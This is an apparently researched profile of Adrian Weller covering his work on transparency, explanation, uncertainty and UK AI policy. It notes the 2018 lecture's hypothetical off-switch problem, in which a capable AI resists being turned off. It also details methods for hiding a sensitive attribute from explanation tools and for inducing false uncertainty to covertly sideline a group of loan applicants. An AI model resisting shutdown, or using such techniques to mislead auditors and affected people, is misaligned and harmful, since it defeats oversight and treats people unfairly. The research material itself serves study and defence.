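# Adrian Weller on Trustworthy Machine Learning and UK AI Policy

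## Adrian Weller's career and stated views on AI safety

Adrian Weller is a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge. He works on trustworthy machine learning, the effort to make learned systems explainable, fair, robust, private and safe enough to rely on. He also heads Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and has advised UK public bodies on AI. Most of his papers have many authors, usually with a student or colleague listed first.

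### From finance to Cambridge

Weller earned a BA in mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge. He writes on his web page, *Adrian Weller* (2026), that he then held senior positions in finance, but he does not name the firms. He later earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Columbia University in New York. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Adrian Weller*, he completed the doctorate in 2014 with the thesis *Methods for Inference in Graphical Models*, supervised by Tony Jebara. Earlier at Columbia, he worked with Jebara and Dan Ellis on software that transcribes the chords in recorded music. Their small improvement to Ellis's existing system made it the best entry in an open competition.

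Weller joined the University of Cambridge's machine learning group in October 2014, according to a university profile. Zoubin Ghahramani advised him in his early years there, according to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment.

Weller's page, dated 15 July 2026, lists his main posts as Director of Research in machine learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute. He holds a Turing AI Fellowship for trustworthy machine learning. He also runs the trust and society programme at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies how AI will affect society, and advises Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In 2022 he received an MBE, a British honour, for services to digital innovation.

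Many biographies of Weller are out of date. Those from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), ELLIS Alicante and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still describe him as the Alan Turing Institute's Programme Director for AI and a board member of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. Weller lists both as past roles.

The Turing has meanwhile gone through a difficult reorganisation. In July 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded that it focus on defence, security and sovereign AI, meaning systems that the UK controls itself. The technology news site The Stack reported that the institute would close, complete or spin out a "significant" number of projects. Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, reported that after a series of resignations, the institute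 launched a new programme that October on defence, national security, health and the environment. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from the institute's public funder, UKRI, still called for significant change and a plan by September 2026. By October 2026 the institute had a new head, George Williamson, who argued for home-grown AI, according to Stan (2026) in *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress".

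Weller's page dates from nine months after the new programme began and still lists his Turing title, so he appears to have kept the post through the first round of changes. No later source confirms this.

The same page lists eight current doctoral students and eight former group members. Two of the former members, Umang Bhatt and Miri Zilka, now hold faculty posts at Cambridge, and Katie Collins is at MIT. Others went to companies such as Google DeepMind and Waymo. Much of the work Weller has co-authored began with these people, especially Bhatt, who worked on explanation and uncertainty.

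### What "trustworthy" adds to "accurate"

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from examples, called training data, rather than from the hand-written rules that ordinary programs use. A feature is any property of an example that the model can use, such as the income on a loan application or a patch of white in a photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs match the answers attached to the examples. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on examples they held back from training.

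That last check can mislead. Weller (2018) explained why with a well-known case in *Trust Transparency and AI*, the Elson Ethics Lecture he gave in St George's Chapel, Windsor, on 26 September 2018. A model trained to tell huskies from wolves labelled one husky a wolf. A saliency method, which marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, highlighted the snow behind the dog. Almost all the wolves in the training data stood in snow, and the huskies did not. The held-back photographs came from the same collection, so the model would have scored well on them, but Weller said it would have called everything a wolf on an Arctic expedition.

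He gave a second example in which the scene does not change. An image model identified a panda with 58% confidence. Researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the model then identified the panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. A careful attacker could also have made the model label it a chair or a tree.

An accurate model is right about cases that resemble those it was tested on, while trustworthiness also concerns how it reaches its answers and how it will behave when conditions change or someone tries to fool it. Besides reliability, Weller asks for fairness, privacy, transparency and "appropriate influence", meaning that a system should not nudge people against their own long-term interests. He acknowledged that these goals can conflict and thought the public should help decide which to favour.

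### Graphical models, random features and the Performer

His early research was more mathematical. A graphical model describes how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. It assigns a score to each combination of values that linked quantities can take. The probability of a complete assignment x is p(x) = (1/Z) × (the product of its scores), where Z is the sum of that product over every possible assignment. With 50 yes-or-no quantities, Z has 2^50 terms, about a thousand trillion, so researchers have to approximate it. Weller and Jebara studied a method called clamping, which fixes one quantity at each of its values in turn, approximates the simpler problem that remains, and adds up the results.

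He then moved to random features, which avoid comparing every item in a collection with every other by turning each item into a short list of partly random numbers. The product of two lists approximates the similarity of the two items. In 2018 Krzysztof Choromanski, Weller and others showed that, under weak conditions, random directions at right angles to one another give better estimates than independent ones. This work led to the Performer in 2021. Transformer language models have an attention step that compares each piece of a text with all the others, so a text of 10,000 pieces needs 100 million comparisons. Each comparison of a query q with a key k involves exp(q·k), which the Performer replaces with a product of random features, φ(q)·φ(k). Leaving aside a scaling step, the whole calculation then has the form (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V, where V holds the information to pass on. Moving the brackets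 to get φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV) gives the same answer without building the table of 100 million entries. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The University of Cambridge abstract reports that the Performer was competitive with other efficient forms of attention in tests on images, text and protein sequences. Choromanski is the first of its thirteen authors and Weller the last.

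### What he has said about risk

Weller's shortest statement on AI safety is in his undated Future of Life Institute entry, *Adrian Weller*. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked him why he cares about "AI existential safety", the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. He answered, without describing any particular catastrophe, that he is passionate about making the development and deployment of AI safe and ethical. As evidence of his interest, he cited the institute's workshops in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar, other workshops he organised himself, and his papers on trustworthy machine learning.

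The 2018 lecture is much more informative, mostly because the audience and the interviewer pressed him. Asked about Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, he replied that many people had legitimate concerns about the long term and that he would not dismiss them. He thought a competent AI could be a concern whether or not it was conscious. As an example, he imagined telling a self-driving car to get from Windsor Castle to Paddington Station as quickly as possible, and the car obeying literally by driving through red lights and buildings. But he also said that for the foreseeable future we were far from algorithms escaping human control.

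He therefore favoured starting with methods that are useful today, such as those for fairness, transparency and privacy, because nobody can know the capabilities of distant systems. He expected these methods to help later as well. This is a sensible hedge, and the husky case shows how it might work, since a tool that exposes a bad shortcut in a small model could lead to one that exposes a bad goal in a large model. The weakness is that a capable system with reasons to hide what it is doing might adapt to inspection, which a shortcut does not do. Present-day methods could look good for years without being tested on such a system.

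Weller also discussed the off-switch problem, which his three examples don't obviously cover. A machine can achieve almost any goal better by staying on, so a sufficiently capable one may resist anyone who tries to turn it off. Weller described a proposed remedy, which is to keep the machine from becoming too confident about what people want, so that it will treat an attempt to turn it off as a sign that it was wrong.

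Suppose the machine estimates a 70% chance that its user would value a planned action at +10 and a 30% chance that the user would value it at −20. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Leaving the user free to stop the action is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the user would stop it in the bad case, which then counts as zero. If the machine were certain of the +10, it would gain nothing by leaving the user free to stop the action.

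Weller thought the idea seemed "quite effective", which was generous. The calculation assumes that the user recognises a bad plan in time, and that the machine is already designed to pursue the user's goals and is only uncertain what they are. Building such a machine is a large part of the original problem. The incentive also shrinks as the machine learns more about its user.

Weller argued that there is always a person who puts an AI tool into use, and that this person must answer for what goes wrong. He called granting algorithms legal or moral personhood "a very dangerous idea" because it would let people blame the algorithm. He also saw a case for holding algorithms to a higher standard than humans, because a mistake in a program, unlike a driver's mistake, can recur millions of times.

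He was cautious about regulation. He praised the UK government as "admirably thoughtful". He preferred a body that would consider the issues over the long term to what he called reflex regulatory responses, and hoped the new CDEI would be that body. He thought the Turing could establish what was technically possible, but society had to make the decisions. He was more willing to consider limits on personalised persuasion, and noted that the law already restricts hate speech and the marketing of alcohol to minors.

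Parts of the lecture are out of date as of 2026. To show how far machines were from common sense, Weller used a captioning program that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat, and he said that humans still wrote nearly all code. He did expect growing data and computing power to keep bringing gains, though he promised them only for narrow perception tasks.

He has kept speaking in public since. His page lists a Radio 4 discussion of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, and of Stuart Russell's Reith Lectures. He also sat on the panel of *Can We Harness A.I. For Good?*, an episode of A Question of Science hosted by Brian Cox and dated 1 October 2025 (Metacast, 2025). Neither the lecture nor the Future of Life Institute statement gives a probability of catastrophe or a date for human-level AI, and a search found no such forecast from him elsewhere.

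### The 2023 paper on agentic systems

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* is the paper closest to these worries. Alan Chan and colleagues presented it in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The *Adrian Weller* page in the dblp bibliography lists Weller twentieth among the paper's 22 authors, so the argument is the group's and may not match his own views in every detail.

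Chan's group treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. The first is underspecification, the extent to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. The second is directness of impact, the extent to which it acts on the world without a human in between. The third is goal-directedness, the extent to which it is designed to pursue a definite objective. The fourth is long-term planning, the extent to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. A spam filter scores low on most of these, while the reckless car to Paddington scores high on at least the first three.

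The group also insists that calling a system agentic does not take responsibility away from the humans who build and run it. On this point the paper does match Weller's own remarks on personhood from five years earlier.

In 2023 much of this was anticipation. AI agents are now in wide use, and the four characteristics describe an ordinary coding agent, which receives a one-line request, works out the steps, runs commands on a real computer and continues for hours. Often one company trained the model, another built a service on it and a customer gave the instruction. Weller's rule from 2018 was to hold to account "whoever it is deploying an algorithm". That rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't settle how the three should share the blame when the agent does something none of them asked for.

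## Transparency: what explanations are for and how they can mislead

When an algorithm refuses someone a loan, people deciding who is accountable will first want to know what the system did and why. Weller examined such requests in a 2017 workshop paper, *Challenges for Transparency*, which he extended in 2019 as *Transparency*. He uses "transparency" to mean giving people information about how a system works or why it reached a decision. He thinks this is often useful but "not a universal good", because its effects depend on who gets the information and what they do with it.

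### Who hears the explanation and who gains from it

Weller lists eight types of transparency. Developers want to see how their system works so that they can debug it. Users may want a general sense of what a system does, or the reason for one decision so that they can check and challenge it. The wider public needs to know a system's strengths and limits. Regulators and crash investigators need a detailed record for assigning liability, and safety standards require information for monitoring and testing. (Telling people how likely an answer is to be wrong is a kind of transparency too.)

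Weller considers these six types broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful, meaning they convey what the system really does without hiding important details. He compares faithfulness to a witness's oath to tell the whole truth, and admits that nobody has a good general test for it.

In types 7 and 8, the user is still the audience, but the beneficiary is the deployer, the organisation that owns and releases the system. A type 7 explanation makes users comfortable enough to keep using the system. A type 8 explanation gets them to do something, as when Amazon explains a recommendation so that the customer will click and buy. Faithfulness offers little protection here, because the deployer can choose whichever faithful explanation suits it best. It usually has plenty to choose from, since different methods can explain the same decision differently, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou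 point out. A bank with four reasons for refusing a loan could truthfully disclose only the one least likely to cause a complaint.

A full and honest explanation can still describe a bad decision. *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (Yeung and Weller, 2018) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. "We refused you because of your race" explains a refusal but also shows that it was unlawful. A person who wants to contest a decision therefore needs both the reasons for it and a legal standard to judge them by.

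### The photocopier

Weller cited *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) to show how little an explanation might need to contain. Researchers asked people at a busy photocopier to let them go first. When the researchers gave no reason, 60% agreed, and when they said they were in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason. Weller worried that a deployer might use an equally empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users".

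Those figures are for small requests. Langer and colleagues also tested larger requests, which Weller's essay leaves out. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a request counted as large when the researcher had more pages to copy than the person in front. For large requests, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% with the empty reason and 42% with the real one, so the empty reason no longer helped. The experiment had only 120 participants across six conditions, or about 20 for each percentage.

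Even so, the small-request result is still cited. A statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the study, including recent ones that accepted it without question. The post also found a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which varied the amount and kind of information in the request. In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, compliance was lower for one kind of reason, which suggests that people were listening.

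The missing condition changes the lesson. An empty explanation may be enough to get someone to accept a film recommendation, but someone refused a mortgage has far more at stake and will probably notice if the bank gives no real reason. To soothe that person, a deployer would need a carefully selected, plausible reason. The study is also weak evidence about algorithms in either direction, because letting a stranger jump the queue is very different from accepting a machine's decision.

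Weller had a better reason to doubt that trust shows an explanation is good. He cited experiments in which people trusted someone more after that person told a well-meant lie. He returned to the subject with John Zerilli and Umang Bhatt in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (2022).

### The road that slows everyone down

The essay's most striking example involves no deception. Six cars travel from s to t, some through u and the rest through v. The roads from s to u and from v to t each take 10 time units per car on the road. The roads from u to t and from s to v each take 50 units plus one per car. Three cars end up going each way, and each trip takes 10 × 3 + (50 + 3) = 83 units.

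Now everyone learns of a road from u to v that takes 10 units plus one for every car. A driver who already goes through u can take it and finish in 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, saving two. But this puts a fourth car on the road from v to t, so the drivers who set out through v now take 53 + 40 = 93. One of them can cut this to 92 by going through u and taking the road to v as well (40 + 12 + 40). Every route now takes 92, and nobody can gain by switching. All six drivers are worse off than before they learned of the road.

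In another version, roadworks add 30 units to the new road half the time. If drivers can't find out when, the road takes an average of 25 units plus one per car, so they avoid it and their trips take 83 units. If they always know, their trips take 83 units when there are roadworks and 92 when there are none, which averages 87.5.

In the 2019 essay, Weller also considers what happens if only a tiny group knows about the road. Its members take about 70 units, while everyone else takes just over 83. If the travel times on the roads were slightly different, telling only this group would make everybody better off, though the group would gain much more. He leaves open whether that is better than having everyone suffer equally, and asks whether choosing the group at random would make it fair.

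The arithmetic is right, but the example is relevant to information that competitors can exploit, and has little relevance to a private explanation given to one person. The drivers lose because each of them acts on the information and slows the others, whereas a patient who learns which symptoms led to a diagnosis delays nobody. Publishing the formula an employer uses to pick ten people from a hundred applicants is more like the road. Applicants who pad their CVs to suit the formula push others down, the others have to do the same, and the score becomes less useful to the employer. Even for roads, secrecy isn't the only remedy, since a high enough toll on the new road would also bring the figure back to 83.

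Another of Weller's examples is closer to the oversight of algorithms. US pension funds had earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds, even though pension investors had much better access to their managers' reasoning. The economist Andrea Prat suggested that when managers know others are watching their actions, they do what a competent manager is expected to do and ignore what they privately know, whereas watching their results does not have this effect.

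### Who uses explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and eight colleagues, including Weller, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations about how explanations are used in practice. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they wanted from them. The other 30 or so discussed how their organisations had used such tools. Most of this second group's organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

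The most common tools scored each feature by its importance to a decision, usually with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. Here the features are the players, and each one's score is its average effect on the output when added to every possible combination of the other features. Thirty features have about a billion combinations, so companies use approximations.

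Engineers were the main audience, and they used the scores to look for faults. One company found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. The people affected by decisions seldom saw the explanations. A firm that worked with lenders could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", but borrowers did not get them. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow, and when it finished, it mostly picked out very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium.

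The interviewees also worried that explanations would reveal private data or make a coincidence in the data look like a cause. In Weller's terms, nearly all the explanations they described provided transparency for developers, and hardly any were the soothing kind he feared. This is only mildly reassuring, because employees may not volunteer that their company manipulates its customers, and because the interviews predate the chatbots that now routinely give the public explanations of their own outputs. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues followed up with a day-long workshop, described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), for academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers, because they thought these groups seldom discussed the problem together.

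### How to hide a sensitive attribute

If engineers and auditors rely on importance scores, a dishonest deployer has a reason to fake them. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, showed how easily this can happen. Weller was the last of the four authors. They began with a trained model and picked a sensitive attribute to conceal, such as sex or race. They then trained the model further, for 100 rounds, to minimise

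L′ = L + (α/n) × Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

L is the ordinary training loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and n is the number of people in the data. xᵢⱼ is the value of the sensitive attribute j for person i. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if that value changed slightly, and α, which they set to 3, controls how heavily the training penalises any such change in the loss. The model therefore learns to stay accurate while appearing not to react to the attribute.

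This works because a slope describes only how a model's output changes very close to a point. Suppose the data records women as 0 and men as 1. The output can be flat near both values but rise sharply somewhere between them, where there is no data, so that men get much higher scores. A method that measures slopes at the data points will then give sex almost no importance.

Dimanov and colleagues tested six explanation methods on four datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. On the income data, SHAP, an approximate Shapley method, ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,821 people before the retraining. Afterwards, the average over ten runs was 0.1. For LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, the number fell from about 4,029 to 29. The modified models were more accurate than models trained with the attribute held constant, which suggests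 that they still used it.

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small. On new data, accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points on three of the datasets and four to six on German credit. But the retraining also changed the decision for about 10% of people in the income data and more than 18% in the reoffending data. An auditor would notice these changes if they had a copy of the original model, but otherwise would have nothing to compare the new model with.

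The retrained models were sometimes less fair than the originals and sometimes fairer, with no consistent pattern. A low importance score is therefore not evidence that a model is fair or unfair. An auditor who can run the model can check better by changing only a person's recorded sex and seeing whether the output changes. Plots in the paper that vary the attribute in much this way do show the model's dependence on it. This check would still miss a model that infers a person's sex from other data, such as the words "husband" and "wife".

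### Proving that an explanation will hold still

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022), by Wicker, Heo and colleagues, including Weller, offers a partial defence. It shows how to calculate a limit on how far anyone can shift an explanation by making small changes to the input or to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training.

The researchers enter a range for each feature, such as an income of £30,000 give or take £500, instead of a single value. They calculate the highest and lowest values each layer of the network could produce, then work backwards through the layers to find the highest and lowest slopes for each feature. If the slope for income must lie between 0.2 and 0.3, no change within the input range can make income look irrelevant. The calculated limits may be wider than the true ones but never narrower. Finding them takes about as much computation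 as running the model four times, so the researchers could also train models to keep the limits close together.

On all six of their datasets, only models trained this way had useful guarantees. The training lowered accuracy on medical images by about 5% for skin conditions and 3% for pneumonia. In a separate test, the group deliberately added bias to financial data, and the bias was easier to detect in their models' explanations than in those from other models.

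The guarantee on the medical images covers changes to the weights of up to 2.5%, and the group says that some model outside that range will always corrupt the explanation. The guarantee protects an honest deployer against tampering, but a dishonest one could still retrain the whole model, as Dimanov's group did, unless a regulator insisted on seeing a certificate. Even then, the certificate would have to cover all inputs between one value of the sensitive attribute and the other. If the slope is close to zero all the way from 0 to 1, the model's output cannot change sharply between them. The medical tests allowed an input change of only 0.025 in each direction, although the guarantee for a small network that reads handwritten digits did cover every possible image.

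### Models that reason through concepts

Another approach is to build the explanation into the model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained models to identify concepts in an X-ray that a doctor would recognise, such as bone spurs, and to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can see which concepts led to the prediction and correct any that are wrong. These models were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

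In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), with Weller as last author, tested this by giving the model one concept at a time. A single concept should reveal little about severity. When they predicted severity from the true value of the tenth concept alone, the typical error was 0.80. A model that had learned concepts and severity together reached 0.44 using its own value for that concept, so the value must have contained other information about the X-ray. Training the two stages separately prevented this, with an error of 0.79. In a model for identifying birds, the "wing pattern" concept responded to the whole bird, though the group accepts that the saliency maps used to show this may be unsuitable.

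In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) object more generally that a number which predicts a concept may also carry other information. A doctor who corrects the "bone spurs" value in such a leaky model could unknowingly change something else. They add a training penalty to remove the extra information.

### Testing instead of understanding

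Weller suggests that people may sometimes ask for transparency when they really want safety. He thinks it may make sense to go ahead with a self-driving car without fully understanding it if it passes demanding tests, as aircraft autopilots must, and accidents are extremely rare. He asks whether anyone would prefer full transparency with more deaths. The 2017 version of his essay used the phrase "much less transparency and far fewer deaths", which he toned down for the 2019 version.

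This is persuasive for cars, because people can see and count crashes. It is much less persuasive for parole, because if a system wrongly keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out that the person would not have reoffended, and the error never appears in the statistics. Weller's husky example also shows that a model can pass its tests for a bad reason.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining opaque models and build ones that people can understand directly. She also argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. The extended essay covers her case in a single sentence, with the claim that a short, simple scoring system will perform well enough in many settings. *You Shouldn't Trust Me* strengthens her case considerably for credit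 and criminal justice, where the data is mostly a table of facts about a person. But a simple score is easier to game, and nobody has a short scoring system that can drive a car or hold a conversation. For these tasks, the only option at present is some mixture of testing and partial explanation.

Much of the visible follow-up to the essay comes from Weller's own collaborators. The deployment study cites it when describing transparency, and Dimanov's group cites it as background. Researchers on public services have a similar concern with audience. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. They want information about systems that award benefits or issue parking fines to connect to people's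 lives and give them some way to act. In his essay, Weller already wanted users to be able to challenge decisions, but this standard goes further and is hard for any public register of algorithms, including the UK's, to meet.

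## Uncertainty: helping people know when a system may be wrong

A clear, faithful explanation can still describe a wrong answer. Much of Weller's co-authored work therefore concerns uncertainty estimates, a model's own measure of how likely its output is to be wrong. An early example was about driverless cars.

### How errors travel through a driverless car

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and five colleagues, with Weller listed last, described a self-driving car's software as a chain. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates what other road users will do, and a decision component plans the car's movements. They worried that later components would rely on a mistake made early in the chain. In the first death involving an assisted driving system, perception had confused the white side of a trailer with bright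 sky, and the motion planner acted on the mistake.

An invented example shows the remedy they proposed. Perception gives a 90% probability that the road is clear, and prediction gives a 90% probability that an oncoming car will wait. If each component passes on only its top answer, the decision component receives "clear" and "will wait", and the car goes. If they pass on the probabilities and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the car slows because there is a 19% chance that at least one is wrong. Independence hardly matters with two components, because the chance that both are right must be between 80% and 90% however the errors are related. With ten components at 90% each, the chance that all are right would be 35% if the errors were independent, but could otherwise be anything from 0% to 90%.

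How cautious the car should be also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a crash is 100 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the car should slow whenever the risk is above about 1%. Either component's 10% doubt would then be enough on its own to justify slowing. The main benefit of passing on probabilities is that the decision component can weigh them against the harm a crash would do.

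To get these probabilities, the group recommended Bayesian deep learning. An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights and gives one output. A Bayesian network considers many sets of weights and averages their predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new input, y is a possible output, D is the training data and w is a set of weights. The term p(w | D) measures how plausible those weights are, given the data. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large network, so the group suggested dropout as a practical approximation. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run, and engineers normally use it only in training. If they leave it on after training and run the same image 50 times, they get 50 different outputs, which vary more when the scene is unlike the training data.

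That scatter reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input, as in an over-exposed photograph, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

The paper's three themes were safety, interpretability and compliance. Interpretability meant that a passenger should be able to ask why the car had suddenly moved left and hear that it was giving a cyclist more space. Compliance meant following the passenger's wishes, such as a request to slow down, as long as they were safe and legal.

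This was a proposal, and McAllister and colleagues did not build the full chain or drive a car with it. They showed images from prototype perception systems, including one that estimated the depth of a car's reflective window wrongly but marked the area as highly uncertain. They acknowledged that the available approximations can understate uncertainty and that passing many samples down the chain may be too slow for a moving car. The method also helps only if the network's output shows some uncertainty where it is wrong. If the perception system had given a 99.9% probability that the trailer was sky, passing on that figure would have changed very little.

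The authors also wanted engineers to train the whole system together, so that perception would get better at spotting the car ahead rather than outlining clouds. This end-to-end approach has done well. Two of the authors, Alex Kendall and Amar Shah, founded the driverless car company Wayve in 2017, which trains a single network to turn sensor data into driving. Wayve has also built language models that comment on the driving and answer questions about it, which is close to what the authors wanted for passengers.

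The Bayesian part of the plan has had less success. A Bayesian chain from camera to steering has not become the usual way to build a driverless car, though prediction systems commonly pass on some uncertainty by producing several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each. Developers check their cars mainly by how they perform in simulation, on test tracks and in supervised driving, and by how their crash rates compare with those of human drivers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 likewise bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers. This approach is closer to Weller's view that demanding tests can sometimes substitute for full transparency.

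### Telling people about uncertainty

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argued that transparency should include telling people how far to rely on a system's outputs. They thought researchers had treated it only as explaining those outputs. Their running example is a tool for diagnosing breast cancer. Because the disease is more common in older women, the training data may include few young patients. If the tool showed high epistemic uncertainty for young patients, its developers would know to collect more data, and a doctor would know to rely more on her own judgement.

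The estimates must first be calibrated, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is different from accuracy. If 10% of patients have cancer, a model that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who has it. The group rated deep ensembles, which train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree, among the best methods for neural networks, though also among those that need the most computation. The 2017 paper had set ensembles aside because their estimates can't always be combined along a chain.

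People may misread even a well-calibrated number. In one survey the group cites, 20% of German and US participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk. In another study, people took "very likely" in a climate report to mean about 60%, when the intended meaning was more than 90%. Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving words and numbers together, and stating the chance of both the good and the bad outcome.

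They also note that some users may trust a system more just because it shows an uncertainty estimate. A deployer could then gain trust by showing a badly calibrated estimate, another example of the soothing explanations that worried Weller in 2017.

A doctor who learns that a model is uncertain will probably want to know why. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, designed a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to a case that would make the model more certain. Changing the inputs freely could produce nonsense, such as an applicant aged −10. The method therefore uses a second model, trained to generate realistic cases from a short code z. It starts from the code for the original case x₀ and adjusts z to minimise

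L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

x(z) is the case generated from the code, H is the first model's uncertainty about it, and d is its distance from the original. The differences between the original case and the final one show which features made the model uncertain.

The group tested this on 40 machine learning graduate students, ten for each of four methods. The students saw one case on which a model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, and had to predict whether it would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE produced the second case, against 62% when people picked it, 62% when it was chosen at random and 53% when it came from a simpler method based on slopes. This is a large gain, but the study tested only whether students could predict the model's behaviour, not whether CLUE helps a doctor or a lender make better decisions. The method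 also does not identify causes. In one example question on reoffending, the uncertain and certain cases differed in race as well as criminal record. That difference might help a developer find a gap in the data, but it would be very bad advice for a defendant.

### Language models that guess

Language models make the problem harder. In a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives to answer "B" is a reasonable measure of its confidence. When the model writes freely, it spreads probability over many ways of phrasing the same answer, so a low probability may only mean that the wording was unusual.

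One approach is to ask the model how confident it is. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tried this on questions from 57 subjects, with the answer choices removed. The models, from the LLaMA and Mistral families, were poorly calibrated, and the more capable ones were no better calibrated. The group then graded a model's answers as right or wrong and trained a small set of extra weights to predict the grades. This worked much better, and 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000.

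Such an estimator might learn only which topics are difficult. To check, the researchers replaced the model's answers with incorrect ones during training but kept the original grades, so that only the questions could help predict them. The resulting estimator did surprisingly well, though much worse than the original, so the original must have used the answers too. Mistral was also better at judging LLaMA-2's answers than LLaMA-2 was. A model can therefore learn to spot likely errors without special knowledge of itself, which makes the paper's title a little misleading.

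In a preliminary study with 181 people, users relied more on a model's answer when a calibrated confidence estimate was high, and they largely ignored random estimates. The calibrated estimates helped the weakest users most and had less effect on average accuracy.

Those were small models by today's standards, but many newer ones still guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In 2026 it found large differences between leading models, which suggests that advanced models can avoid frequent guessing. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

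### When abstention does harm

The obvious use for an uncertainty estimate seems to be abstention, where a model makes no decision when it is too uncertain. Two 2025 papers that Weller co-authored show how abstention can go wrong.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain customers without openly refusing them. It retrains its model to be less confident about these people while still predicting correctly. With C possible answers, the training pushes the probability of the correct answer towards ε + (1 − ε)/C and that of each wrong answer towards (1 − ε)/C. A loan has two possible outcomes, repayment and default, so with ε = 0.2 the correct answer gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 60%. If the model abstains below, say, 70%, the whole group goes to a slow manual review, and many may give up.

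The researchers tried this on credit data, targeting people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. Accuracy stayed at about 92% overall and 94% in the targeted group, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing.

Calibration reveals the trick, because a model that is 60% confident about these people should be right about 60% of the time, not 94%. The group's proposed audit compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference set of cases. A cryptographic proof lets the lender show that it used its real model without revealing the model. The audit fails if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. Poor calibration can also have an innocent cause, so it is only a reason to investigate. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person on the credit data. For a larger model that estimates age from faces, it took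 333 seconds per image, so 1,000 images would take almost four days.

An honest lender can cause a similar problem by accident. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about groups with little training data. The usual measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no prediction with probability p is its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.47 when p is 90%. A lender that withholds every prediction whose entropy is above a set threshold applies the same rule to everyone, but people from under-represented groups will more often wait longer and depend on the judgement of individual loan officers, which varies.

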